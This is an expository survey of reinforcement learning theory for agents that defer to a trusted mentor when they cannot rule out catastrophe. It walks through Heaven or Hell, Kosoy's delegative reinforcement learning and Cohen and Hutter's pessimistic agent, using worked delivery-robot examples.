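# Agents that ask a mentor for help when they cannot rule out catastrophe

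## Why an agent that learns by trial needs someone to ask

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Nobody gives it the right answers, so it tries different actions, observes the results, and gradually settles on those that bring the most reward. This works well for board games and simulators, where a bad move loses one game, but badly for a surgical robot or a self-driving car, because some of the mistakes it would learn from are irreversible.

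A program can get around this if it has someone to ask. When it cannot rule out that an action is disastrous, it hands the decision to a trusted person or to an existing program with a good record, and it acts by itself only where it has grounds to. There is little theory of such agents compared with the rest of learning theory. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) suggest in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the reason may be a basic difficulty in modelling how an agent should learn about a new action other than by trying it.

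### Terms

An agent is a system that picks an action at each time step and then receives an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. For example, the software of a robot that delivers parcels in an office building is an agent if it receives a reward of 1 for each delivery. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent has observed so far. "Go to the charger when the battery is below 20%, and otherwise fetch the next parcel" is a policy.

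A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after each action, for example "the wheels slip on the polished floor one time in ten". A Bayesian agent holds several world-models and gives each a probability. These probabilities are called the prior before the agent has seen any data, and the posterior afterwards. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for "one time in ten" and "one time in two", and then its wheels slip. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of a slip under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The posterior is 1/6 for the first hypothesis and 5/6 for the second. Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero. The assumption fails in this example if the wheels really slip one time in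 three.

The simplest environments are Markov decision processes, or MDPs. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The delivery robot's state, for example, might be its location and battery level. Much of the work on agents that ask for help studies more general environments, where what happens next may depend on the entire history. It does so because an agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same state twice.

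A trap is a state from which the agent can never again reach high reward, such as the foot of a staircase for a robot that nobody will pick up. A multichain MDP is an MDP in which some states may be unreachable from others, so actions can be irreversible. A catastrophe is a mistake whose harm no later good behaviour can make up for. Plaut and colleagues use the word for smaller disasters, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle, as well as larger ones, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure.

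Discounting gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 of its face value. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the present position onwards:

V = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy that collects a reward of 1 forever has value 1, and one that collects 1/2 forever has value 1/2.

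Regret is how much worse the agent does than a stated standard, summed over the whole run. If the standard is a human courier who delivers 100 parcels and the robot delivers 80, the robot's regret is 20. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps T. For instance, a regret of √T is 1,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step.

The mentor is a trusted human or policy that chooses or shows an action when the agent asks. Some papers use "advisor" or "demonstrator" for the mentor, and "querying", "deferring" or "delegating" for asking. A mentor-model is a hypothesis about the mentor's policy, such as "the mentor always takes the lift". Regret is measured against the best possible policy in most textbooks, but for asking agents it is usually measured against the mentor, who may not be optimal.

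### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example of the difficulty. An agent starts in a state with two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other to Hell, where it is always 0. The agent cannot move between Heaven and Hell, and nothing in the start state indicates which action leads to which.

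Suppose a fair coin decides which action leads to Hell, and the agent takes the left-hand action with probability p. Its chance of ending in Hell is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is. An agent in Hell loses one unit of reward at each of T steps, so the expected regret is T/2, and the expected average loss per step is one half however long the run lasts. (Plaut and colleagues give an agent in Hell a regret of T − 1, because their agent spends the first step in the start state. This makes no difference for long runs.)

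More computing power or a better learning algorithm would not help the agent. It learns with certainty which action was the good one after a single step, but by then the information is useless. Refusing to choose would not help either. If the agent could stand still at a reward of 0, it would lose T in total reward, as much as it would in Hell.

If a mentor knows the way, the agent can ask once, see which action the mentor takes, and copy it. That one question in T steps reduces its regret from T/2 to zero. The mentor only has to act well at the one point where the agent's own experience is no help. It does not have to explain anything or describe the environment.

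### How standard theory avoids the problem

Many papers prove sublinear regret for agents that have no one to ask, under assumptions that remove Hell from the problem.

Many results assume resets, meaning that the run is divided into episodes and somebody puts the agent back in the start state after each one. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the agent loses at most 100 units of reward by visiting Hell. It then chooses correctly in every later episode, so its total regret never exceeds 100.

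Other results assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Theorists call such an environment communicating or ergodic (the two definitions differ in detail). Under this assumption, the agent can leave Hell. If getting from Hell to Heaven takes 20 steps, the agent loses about 20 units of reward by choosing wrongly at first, so it can try everything and still recover.

A less obvious device changes the measure of success by comparing the agent with a better policy only from the states the agent has already reached, rather than over the whole run. In Hell every action gives a reward of 0, so no policy could do better from there, and the agent's measured regret is zero. The standard model of online learning has a similar effect because it evaluates the agent and its competitor on the same sequence of inputs, ignoring that the competitor might have reached better ones.

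Neither a reset nor good performance afterwards can undo irreversible harm, such as a patient's death or a car crash. Training a system entirely in a laboratory or simulator, where every error is recoverable, may be enough for narrow tasks. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after its release, and that machine learning systems often behave unpredictably in them. Some researchers instead give the agent advance knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy that is certain to be safe. This works where the designers can supply that knowledge, though some of these results also require resets.

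Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that assuming a world without traps can do more damage than the usual idealised assumptions in theory. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one built for a world without traps has no reason to avoid them, so it may fail completely when there is one. They compare the situation with human childhood. Parents spend years arranging a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from nearly any accident, such as a broken arm, and won't suffer one like a broken neck. They hope that by the end of childhood the child can tell which experiments are too dangerous to try.

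### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Heaven or Hell rules out low regret against the best policy. A weaker goal is asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. This standard doesn't count past mistakes, so an agent in Hell already meets it.

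Cohen and colleagues prove that even this demand is ruinous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal, then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or, from some time on, the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause it. The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value there does not approach the maximum of 1.

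The proof rests on a lemma called "Try Everything": if the agent keeps getting the opportunity to carry out some short plan, it must do so infinitely often. Suppose the plan is to drive the delivery robot onto the top step of the staircase, and the agent only ever does this three times. Now imagine a second environment, identical to the real one until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the guarantee of optimality has to cover it. Since the agent never makes the fourth attempt, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. But in the second one it passes up a value of 1 every time it comes to the stairs, and by the No Heaven assumption the value it gets instead stays short of 1. Its shortfall there therefore never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for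 any other finite number of attempts.

If each visit to the top step brings a 1% chance of a fatal fall, the robot's chance of surviving 500 visits is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. A weaker version of optimality, which requires only that the average shortfall approach zero, leads to nearly the same result.

The theorem allows for the agent losing access to the staircase before it falls. Cohen and colleagues call this outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world can always find some way to destroy itself unless it has lost most of its powers. The label fits a human being or an autopilot, but not a chess program, which cannot destroy itself and is no less capable for that. For narrow systems, the theorem is therefore less alarming than the paper's title suggests.

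The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the aim of becoming optimal. A small example in the same paper shows that a plain Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, may stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior probability that it never gives a reward is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the doubtful action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again.

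Such an agent may miss a large reward, and it may be safe, but its safety isn't guaranteed. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that the agent's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. A co-author of the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. He was right not to jump, but he relied on beliefs he had largely learned from other people. A program that starts without such beliefs has to get them from somewhere, and Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own.

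### What an asking agent should achieve

The papers on asking agents want three things:

- safety, in the sense that the agent does not cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided
- performance close to the mentor's, or better
- a rate of asking that falls to zero as the run gets longer.

An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor and performs exactly as well, but it saves the mentor no work and can never do better. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, that does save the mentor work, but they do not prove that it is safe. Mentee never explores by itself. It lets the mentor act with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from watching, about both the environment and the mentor's policy. Because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, this probability goes to zero, and Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's long-run value at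 least matches the mentor's. But when Mentee acts by itself, it follows its best current guess, and a bad generalization can still take it into a trap.

Safety also requires a stricter regret bound. Suppose an agent runs for T steps with a 1/T chance of catastrophe at each. The average risk per step goes to zero as T grows, which would satisfy the usual requirement of sublinear regret. But the chance of getting through the whole run is (1 − 1/T)ᵀ, or about 37% for large T. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret, not just the average, must go to zero as T grows. A risk of 1/T² per step would meet this requirement, since the total risk is at most 1/T.

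The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues treats safety as part of performance. In a multichain MDP, an agent that often ends in Hell cannot earn nearly as much as a good mentor, so it is enough to require sublinear regret and a sublinear number of questions. This works only if the reward reflects the harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) treats safety separately, to protect against bad events that the designers never thought to describe.

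### The rule "act only if no possible world makes this fatal"

The most cautious way to use a mentor is for the agent to act by itself only if the action isn't fatal in any world it considers possible, and to ask otherwise. This rule is certainly safe if the mentor is trustworthy and the true world is among those considered. It also makes the agent useless, and the easiest way to see why is through a construction that Cohen and Hutter use in a safety proof.

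Suppose the delivery robot is about to drive down a corridor it has used a thousand times. Imagine a twin of the true world that has been identical to it until now, but where driving down the corridor at this step ends all reward forever. An open-minded agent gives some prior probability to every world a computer could simulate, including this twin.

Until the robot drives, no evidence can make the twin less probable relative to the true world. Everything that has happened so far was equally probable in both worlds, so Bayes' rule has multiplied their probabilities by the same numbers, and the ratio between them has not changed. If the true world began with a probability of 1/100 and the twin with 1/100,000, the twin is still a thousand times less probable after a million uneventful steps. The twin's own probability may even have grown, since evidence that raises the true world's to 0.9 also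 raises the twin's to 0.0009.

The same construction works for every other action, including standing still and actions the agent has seen the mentor take many times. If the robot drove and survived, it would rule out this twin, but there is another in which the next step is fatal, and another for the step after that. Under the literal rule, the robot therefore asks at every step, forever. It is as safe as the mentor only because the mentor takes every action. Even this safety depends on trust in the mentor rather than evidence, since the mentor's choice is also fatal in some conceivable world.

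More data does not solve this, because the rule treats a probability of one in a trillion the same as a probability of one half. If the robot's list of worlds contained no twins, experience could establish once and for all that an action is safe, but the robot's safety would then depend on the list being right. To become self-sufficient, an agent has to disregard some of the ways it could conceivably die, and designs differ in how they choose which ones. Some start from a finite list of worlds, while some leave out worlds with too little posterior probability or disasters that take too long to describe. Others instead estimate what the mentor would do, or how closely the present situation resembles one where the mentor has already shown what to do.

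## Ruling out dangerous hypotheses from a finite list

Giving an agent a finite list of possible worlds to consider is one way to stop it from asking for help forever. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this design in a series of online posts in 2017 and then in a paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper proves that an agent with such a list can do almost as well as the best possible policy if it sometimes asks a mentor, even in an environment with traps and no resets. When the agent asks, the mentor acts in its place for one step, and the agent sees both the action and the state that follows.

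### What is on the list

The agent starts with N hypotheses and gives each the same prior probability. Each hypothesis consists of a mentor-model and a world-model, which is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. All the hypotheses share the same states, actions and rewards, so the agent is unsure only of where its actions lead and how the mentor behaves. One of the N hypotheses must be true.

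Kosoy also requires the mentor to be "sane", which has two parts. First, the mentor never takes an action that lowers the long-run value, meaning the best value still attainable as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A delay of 20 steps doesn't lower this value, because 20 steps are a negligible part of a very long future, but entering a trap does. Second, in every state, the mentor's probability of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent is greater than some number ε. Each hypothesis must pair its world-model with a mentor-model that is sane for that world-model.

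### How the agent chooses

The agent works in periods of L steps.

1. At the start of a period, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. This technique is called posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If there is even one under which the mentor never would, the agent asks.
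3. It updates its posterior by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it asked, the mentor's action.
4. It strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent rules out the hypothesis it is currently following, then for the rest of the period it takes any action that passes the check, and it asks the mentor for help when no action passes.

The check tests for danger indirectly, by relying on the mentor's sanity. If the mentor might take an action under some hypothesis, the action cannot lead into a trap under that hypothesis. An action that passes the check is therefore safe under every hypothesis on the list. For the same reason, the mentor's choices are evidence about which hypothesis is true. If an action is fatal in some state under a hypothesis, then under that hypothesis the mentor has zero probability of taking it there. When the mentor does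 take it, Bayes' rule reduces the hypothesis's probability to zero.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the same junction with every parcel and can take the ramp or the lift. It has three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Ramp | Lift | Probability that the mentor takes the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe, 10 minutes | safe, 20 minutes | 0.2 |
| B | fatal | safe, 20 minutes | 0 |
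| C | safe, 10 minutes | fatal | 1 |

At first each hypothesis has probability 1/3. If the robot draws A or C, it plans to take the ramp, but the mentor never takes the ramp under B. If it draws B, it plans to take the lift, which the mentor never takes under C. So the robot asks for help whichever hypothesis it draws.

Suppose A is true and the mentor takes the lift. This eliminates C. The probability of the mentor's choice was 0.8 under A and 1 under B, so A now has probability 4/9 and B has 5/9. The lift is safe under both, so the robot takes it without asking whenever it draws B. Whenever it draws A, it would choose the ramp and has to ask again. If the mentor takes the lift a second time, the probability of A falls to 0.39.

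The mentor will probably take the ramp eventually. That eliminates B, and from then on the robot takes the ramp every time and needs 10 minutes per trip. The mentor averages 18 minutes because it takes the ramp only once in five trips.

The agent can rule out the true hypothesis if its probability falls below the threshold η. If η is 0.1, A is true and the mentor happens to take the lift ten times in a row, the probability of A falls to 0.097 and the robot rules it out. The chance of ten lifts in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The robot then uses the lift forever, so it is still safe but slower than it could be. In other cases, ruling out the true hypothesis can be fatal, because the agent no longer checks its actions against it.

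Kosoy accepts this risk so that the agent can act when a danger is very improbable but not ruled out. The threshold also deals with the twin worlds that made the literal rule useless. If the list contains 1,000 twins, each with a fatal corridor at a different step, the robot may have to ask 1,000 times, but each drive the mentor makes down the corridor eliminates one twin. The robot doesn't ask about twins with a probability below η.

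### The regret bound

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not against the mentor, and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. Let H stand for 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9999, H is 10,000. Let A be the number of actions, and let τ measure how much reward a non-fatal mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. If η and L are chosen well and H is large enough, then whichever hypothesis is true,

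regret < C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) / H ]^(1/4)

where C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate.

The regret bound therefore falls as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer makes it ten times smaller. The total unscaled loss of reward grows as H^(3/4), which is sublinear. The number of questions grows as H^(1/4), though the agent has a small probability of asking more, which goes to zero as H grows. The bound doesn't depend on how severe the traps are, because τ covers only mistakes the agent can recover from.

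The bound is informative only for very long horizons. For the robot's three hypotheses and two actions, with ε at 0.1 and τ at 20, the product before dividing by H is about 200,000. If C were 1, the bound would drop below 1, the worst possible regret, only for a horizon of more than 200,000 steps, and it would reach 0.1 at about two billion steps. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

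### Where the bound comes from

The proof first bounds the average regret over all the hypotheses on the list:

average regret ≤ C · [ ηN + τ/L + √(L · ln N / (ηH)) + (L · ln N / (η²H)) · (1/ε + A) ]

Each of the four terms covers one way of losing reward.

The term ηN accounts for the risk that the agent strikes the true hypothesis off its list. While that hypothesis is on the list, the agent never enters a trap, because each of its own actions has passed the check against it and the mentor's actions are safe by assumption. Each time the agent strikes off a hypothesis, the chance that it was the true one is at most η, and the agent can do this at most N − 1 times before it has struck off the true one. The total risk therefore never exceeds η(N − 1), however long the agent runs. To handle the remaining terms, Kosoy imagines that the agent learns which hypothesis is true whenever it would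 otherwise strike that hypothesis off, then adds this risk back at the end.

The term τ/L accounts for what the agent loses by changing plans. At the end of a period, the agent may be in an inconvenient state for its next plan, and it loses at most about τ getting out of that state. Longer periods make these changes less frequent.

The square-root term accounts for reward lost while the agent follows a wrong hypothesis. This happens only when the wrong plan earns less than the right one would have, and the difference is evidence the agent can use to correct its beliefs. Kosoy measures the agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, which starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero, so the agent can make only a limited amount of this kind of mistake.

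The last term covers the loss from asking, since the mentor may choose a poor action. Entropy also limits the number of questions. Suppose the agent asks about the action it intended to take. Under the hypothesis the agent is following, the mentor takes this action with probability above ε, and under some other hypothesis the mentor never takes it. Both hypotheses are on the list, so each has probability at least η. The mentor's choice therefore reduces the entropy by an average of order ηε, and the agent can ask at most roughly ln N/(ηε) times. In the robot's case, the entropy starts at ln 3, or 1.10. The first question reduces it by 0.51 on average, and the second, asked after the mentor has taken the lift once, reduces it by about 0.08.

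### Why the agent has to know its horizon

With a lower threshold η, the agent is less likely to discard the true hypothesis but asks more questions. Longer periods reduce the loss from changing plans, but they also keep the agent on a wrong plan for longer. To balance these effects, η should fall as H^(−1/4) and the period length L should grow as H^(1/4), which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. The agent therefore becomes more cautious as H, the length of the future at stake, increases.

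The designers must therefore fix the discount factor before the agent starts. An agent tuned for a horizon of 10,000 steps has a threshold ten times higher than one tuned for 100 million. If its owners later care about the longer horizon, its risk of ruling out the true hypothesis stays at the level they accepted for the shorter one. Learning theorists say that such an algorithm is not "anytime".

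*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) is an earlier version of the paper with the Heaven or Hell example. It correctly objects that Kosoy's theorem is not a no-regret guarantee, because the theorem doesn't show that a single agent's average regret per step goes to zero over time. The theorem shows instead that agents tuned for longer horizons lose a smaller share of the attainable value. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues also compares runs of different fixed lengths.

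### From a soft maximizer to a sane mentor

Kosoy's first version of the design, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), required much more of the mentor. The agent cannot see the reward and has to infer its goal from the mentor's behaviour. But the design also works in environments that are not MDPs, and the set of hypotheses may be countably infinite.

The mentor in this version may be a "soft maximizer", which is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The larger the number β, the rarer these mistakes are. The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon. A comment under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the exponent. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than t^(−1/3)/β, as a share of the value of the whole run. Over t steps, these losses add up to about t^(2/3)/β. The agent asks at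 most about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time because the mentor is imperfect, which adds about t^(2/3)/β more. A lower threshold would increase the losses from asking, and a higher one would increase the losses from acting alone. The total goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The mentor may still fall into a trap, but the expected loss from this also goes to zero.

This requirement on the mentor is less severe when the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, since an ordinary soft maximizer of the next reward meets it. In other environments, the mentor has to understand the long-term consequences of each action, which means knowing the environment in some sense. Kosoy argues that some such knowledge is unavoidable, because in a situation like Heaven or Hell the agent cannot be sure of choosing well unless someone knows which choice is good. If the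 mentor has only beliefs about the environment, Kosoy proves a weaker result, that the agent approaches the best performance possible according to those beliefs, provided the agent's prior treats them as well calibrated.

In October 2017, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* replaced the soft maximizer with the sane mentor, which only has to avoid catastrophic actions and give a nearly optimal one some positive probability, without having to prefer good actions to mediocre ones. A variant also allows for states in which the mentor becomes unreliable. To make do with this weaker condition, Kosoy let the agent see the reward and restricted the environment to finite MDPs. According to Kosoy, the guaranteed regret grows like the horizon to the power 2/3 with the stronger mentor, compared with 3/4 in the 2019 paper.

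*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* concedes that even this condition is unrealistic for humans, since it assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. Suppose gas is slowly leaking into the robot's building. Every minute of delay risks an explosion, so every action except the best response lowers the long-run value, and a sane mentor would have to respond perfectly. An agent with such a mentor can prevent only the disasters that the mentor could have prevented alone.

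A month later, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxed the condition for these cases. It divides states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending. The mentor must be sane only in the safe states, and may lose long-run value at some rate in the dangerous ones. The regret bound then depends on this rate, the discount factor, and how long the best policy would take to remove the danger. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announced Kosoy's paper, an agent of this type can deal with catastrophes that its mentor could not.

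### How the agent outperforms its mentor

A sane mentor can perform very badly. Suppose there are ten safe actions, and one always gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. A mentor who picks at random is sane for any ε below 0.1 and earns 0.1 per step. An agent that always asked would earn the same, so its regret would be 0.9 for any horizon. Kosoy's agent learns only which actions are safe from the mentor, and which one is best from the rewards. Its value approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

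The agent can do this because it uses the mentor's behaviour as a limit on what it may do rather than as a model to copy. But if the mentor never took the ramp, the robot could not learn from the mentor that the ramp is safe. The second part of the sanity condition excludes this case by requiring the mentor to try an optimal action now and then. A mentor who is safe but too timid to do this would leave the agent with no guarantee of reaching the best policy.

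### Asking for a simulation instead

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent specify a policy and request a roll-out, a simulated run of that policy from its current state. The agent doesn't need anyone to recommend an action. In Heaven or Hell, it could request a roll-out that begins with the left-hand action. If every reward in the simulation is 0, it knows to go right, without having entered Hell.

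Maillard and colleagues use a version of regret they call active regret. They prove that their algorithm's active regret grows as √T in a large class of multichain MDPs, while the number of simulated steps grows only as log T. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard learning algorithms that explore without help.

The rates look better than Kosoy's, but roll-outs require a simulator that is accurate about actions nobody should try, whereas a sane mentor only needs to know some safe actions. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the bound for roll-outs contains a parameter that roughly measures how bad an action can be. In the worst case, this parameter makes the regret linear in T, which is no better than choosing blindly in Heaven or Hell. Kosoy's bound has no such parameter because her agent never enters a trap as long as it keeps the truth on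 its list.

### What the finite list leaves out

Even a finite list can be far too long for the bound to be useful. If a robot doesn't know 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a building, it needs 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million. Because the bound contains N⁶/H, it then guarantees nothing for horizons shorter than about 10³⁶ steps, even with all the other factors set to 1. The average over the list is more favourable, but still requires about 10¹² steps. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, and leaves them to future work. A longer list also requires more computation, because the agent has to update every hypothesis at every step.

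The agent does not need to see the same state twice. A hypothesis such as "every ramp in this building is fatal" covers all the ramps, so the agent can eliminate it after seeing the mentor use one. But if each ramp could be safe or fatal independently of the others, the agent would learn nothing about one ramp from the mentor's choice at another. The list of hypotheses would double with every ramp, and in an environment that never repeats, no finite list could cover all the combinations. Later work on infinite state spaces replaces the list with an assumption about similar states.

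Leaving the true hypothesis off the list is more dangerous than making the list too long. Suppose the ramp is safe when dry and fatal when wet, but none of the robot's three hypotheses takes the weather into account. The mentor, who is sane, takes the ramp on a dry day, which eliminates B. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, concludes that the ramp is safe, and drives onto it in the rain.

An infinite list is only a partial remedy. Kosoy proves a result for infinite lists whose members can be numbered. The agent considers only the first few hypotheses when its horizon is short, and more as the horizon grows. Every hypothesis is eventually included, so for a long enough horizon the agent does nearly as well as possible whichever one is true. But the result gives no rate that holds for the whole list. For any particular horizon, the true hypothesis may be one the agent doesn't yet consider,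 and then the agent has no protection from traps.

Environments more general than finite MDPs cause a separate problem. *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* (2017), another of Kosoy's posts, constructs two hypotheses that no agent can learn to handle with only a sane mentor, because after one of the available actions it is too late to correct anything. The post suggests requiring the mentor to also avoid small losses far in the future, though Kosoy suspects this may be too strict. Kosoy prefers to use incomplete models, which describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis could be a game with known rules against an opponent who may do anything, instead of an MDP.

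## Planning for the worst of the plausible world-models

A finite list of world-models doesn't protect an agent whose actual world is missing from it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter use an infinite list, which can include every world a computer could simulate, and these worlds need not be MDPs. Their only assumption about the mentor is that its policy is on a second list, of mentor-models. To stop the agent from asking for help forever, they let it disregard the least probable worlds and plan for the worst of the others.

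### Which worlds the agent plans for

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their probabilities add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It then finds the lowest value that each policy has in any of these models. This is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent adopts the policy for which it is highest:

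chosen policy = the π that maximises min V(π, ν), with ν ranging over the models kept

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the next building through a corridor it knows or across a snow-covered courtyard it has never entered. It has four world-models, which differ in what lies under the snow.

| World-model | Posterior probability | Value of the courtyard | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
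| Paving | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gravel | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mud | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Pond | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.95, the robot keeps Paving, Gravel and Mud, whose probabilities add up to 0.98. The courtyard is worth at least 0.7 in all three, so the robot crosses it. If β is 0.985, 0.98 isn't enough, so the robot has to keep Pond as well. The courtyard's pessimistic value is then 0, and the robot takes the corridor. An ordinary Bayesian agent would cross the courtyard, which has an expected value of 0.836.

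Kosoy's agent permanently discards improbable hypotheses, whereas the pessimistic agent selects its models again at every step and can return to one it had ignored if new evidence favours it. The pessimistic agent also learns less from the mentor's choices, because it updates its world-models only on observations and rewards. For example, it doesn't treat a mentor's avoidance of the courtyard as evidence of a pond.

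Planning for the worst case is an old idea. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Other researchers had agents plan for the worst case within a margin of error around known transition probabilities. But an agent can know these probabilities everywhere only if it has already experienced the failures it should avoid.

### When the agent asks

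A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it relies on the mentor to do so. At each step, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its posterior. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model, and Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It asks the mentor for help when X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever Y is 0, which means that every policy earns nothing in at least one of the world-models it has kept.

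Suppose the robot is certain that the mentor would cross the courtyard. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic value of the robot's own plan, Y, is 0.7. If it draws Paving, X is 0.9, and the chance that Z is below 0.2 is 10%. If it draws Gravel, the chance is 5%, and if it draws Mud or Pond, it doesn't ask. Its overall chance of asking is 7.5%. With β at 0.985, Y is only 0.5 and the overall chance rises to 17.3%. The more pessimistic robot asks more often, although the rule has no term for danger, because the danger of the pond lowers Y and makes the mentor's plan look better by comparison. If the mentor then crosses safely, the robot can rule out Pond.

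The random number Z must sometimes be close to 0, so that the agent sometimes asks even when the mentor seems only slightly better. It must also sometimes exceed 1, so that the agent acts alone often enough to learn the results of its own policy. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true rewards never fall below some small positive number. The agent still considers a reward of zero possible, but as it learns, its pessimistic value eventually stays above zero, so it no longer has to ask because of a zero value.

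### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove two results that hold with probability 1. The value of the agent's policy at least approaches the mentor's, and may exceed it, and the probability that the agent asks for help goes to zero. Both results hold for any β between 0 and 1, provided the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists.

The proof begins with a lemma about Bayesian learning. In the long run, either a world-model's posterior probability falls to zero or its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The models the agent keeps therefore eventually agree on what will happen if it continues with its current policy, so the pessimistic value of that policy approaches its true value.

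The mentor might still know a better policy that the agent has never tried. Suppose the mentor's value keeps exceeding the agent's by 0.1. The posterior probabilities of the true world and the mentor's true policy never approach zero, so the agent keeps a real chance of drawing both and asking. From time to time it asks at several steps in a row and learns where that many steps of the mentor's policy lead. If those steps brought the extra reward, the agent would include them in its own plan, so the mentor's advantage must come from later rewards. The same argument applies to any number of steps. But with a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards at least 22 steps away are together worth less than 0.1, so the mentor's advantage cannot stay that large.

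The second result follows from the first part of the argument. Eventually, every pair of world-model and mentor-model that remains plausible predicts a value at most a tiny amount higher than that of the agent's own plan, so Z is very rarely small enough for the agent to ask.

Neither result includes a time limit. The probability of asking could fall so slowly that the agent never stops asking. If it were 1/t at step t, the expected number of questions would be about 14 in the first million steps, but it would keep growing without limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments, and that the only finite bounds they know of there concern prediction. However, Heaven or Hell rules out low regret only for an agent with no one to ask. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved a rate, relative to the best of several mentors, for a simpler agent that becomes pessimistic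 by rescaling its rewards.

The performance results also don't measure safety because, like asymptotic optimality, they ignore past mistakes. For example, a robot stuck at the foot of the staircase matches its mentor's performance if the mentor would be stuck there too.

### Leaving the first time to the mentor

The safety result, which Cohen and Hutter call the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, concerns unprecedented events. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, for instance all those in which the robot has just driven into a pond. Let μ be the true world and w(μ) its prior probability. Then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

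1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where c_E is a positive number that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause E while choosing for the agent. If the mentor can be trusted not to, E will probably never happen.

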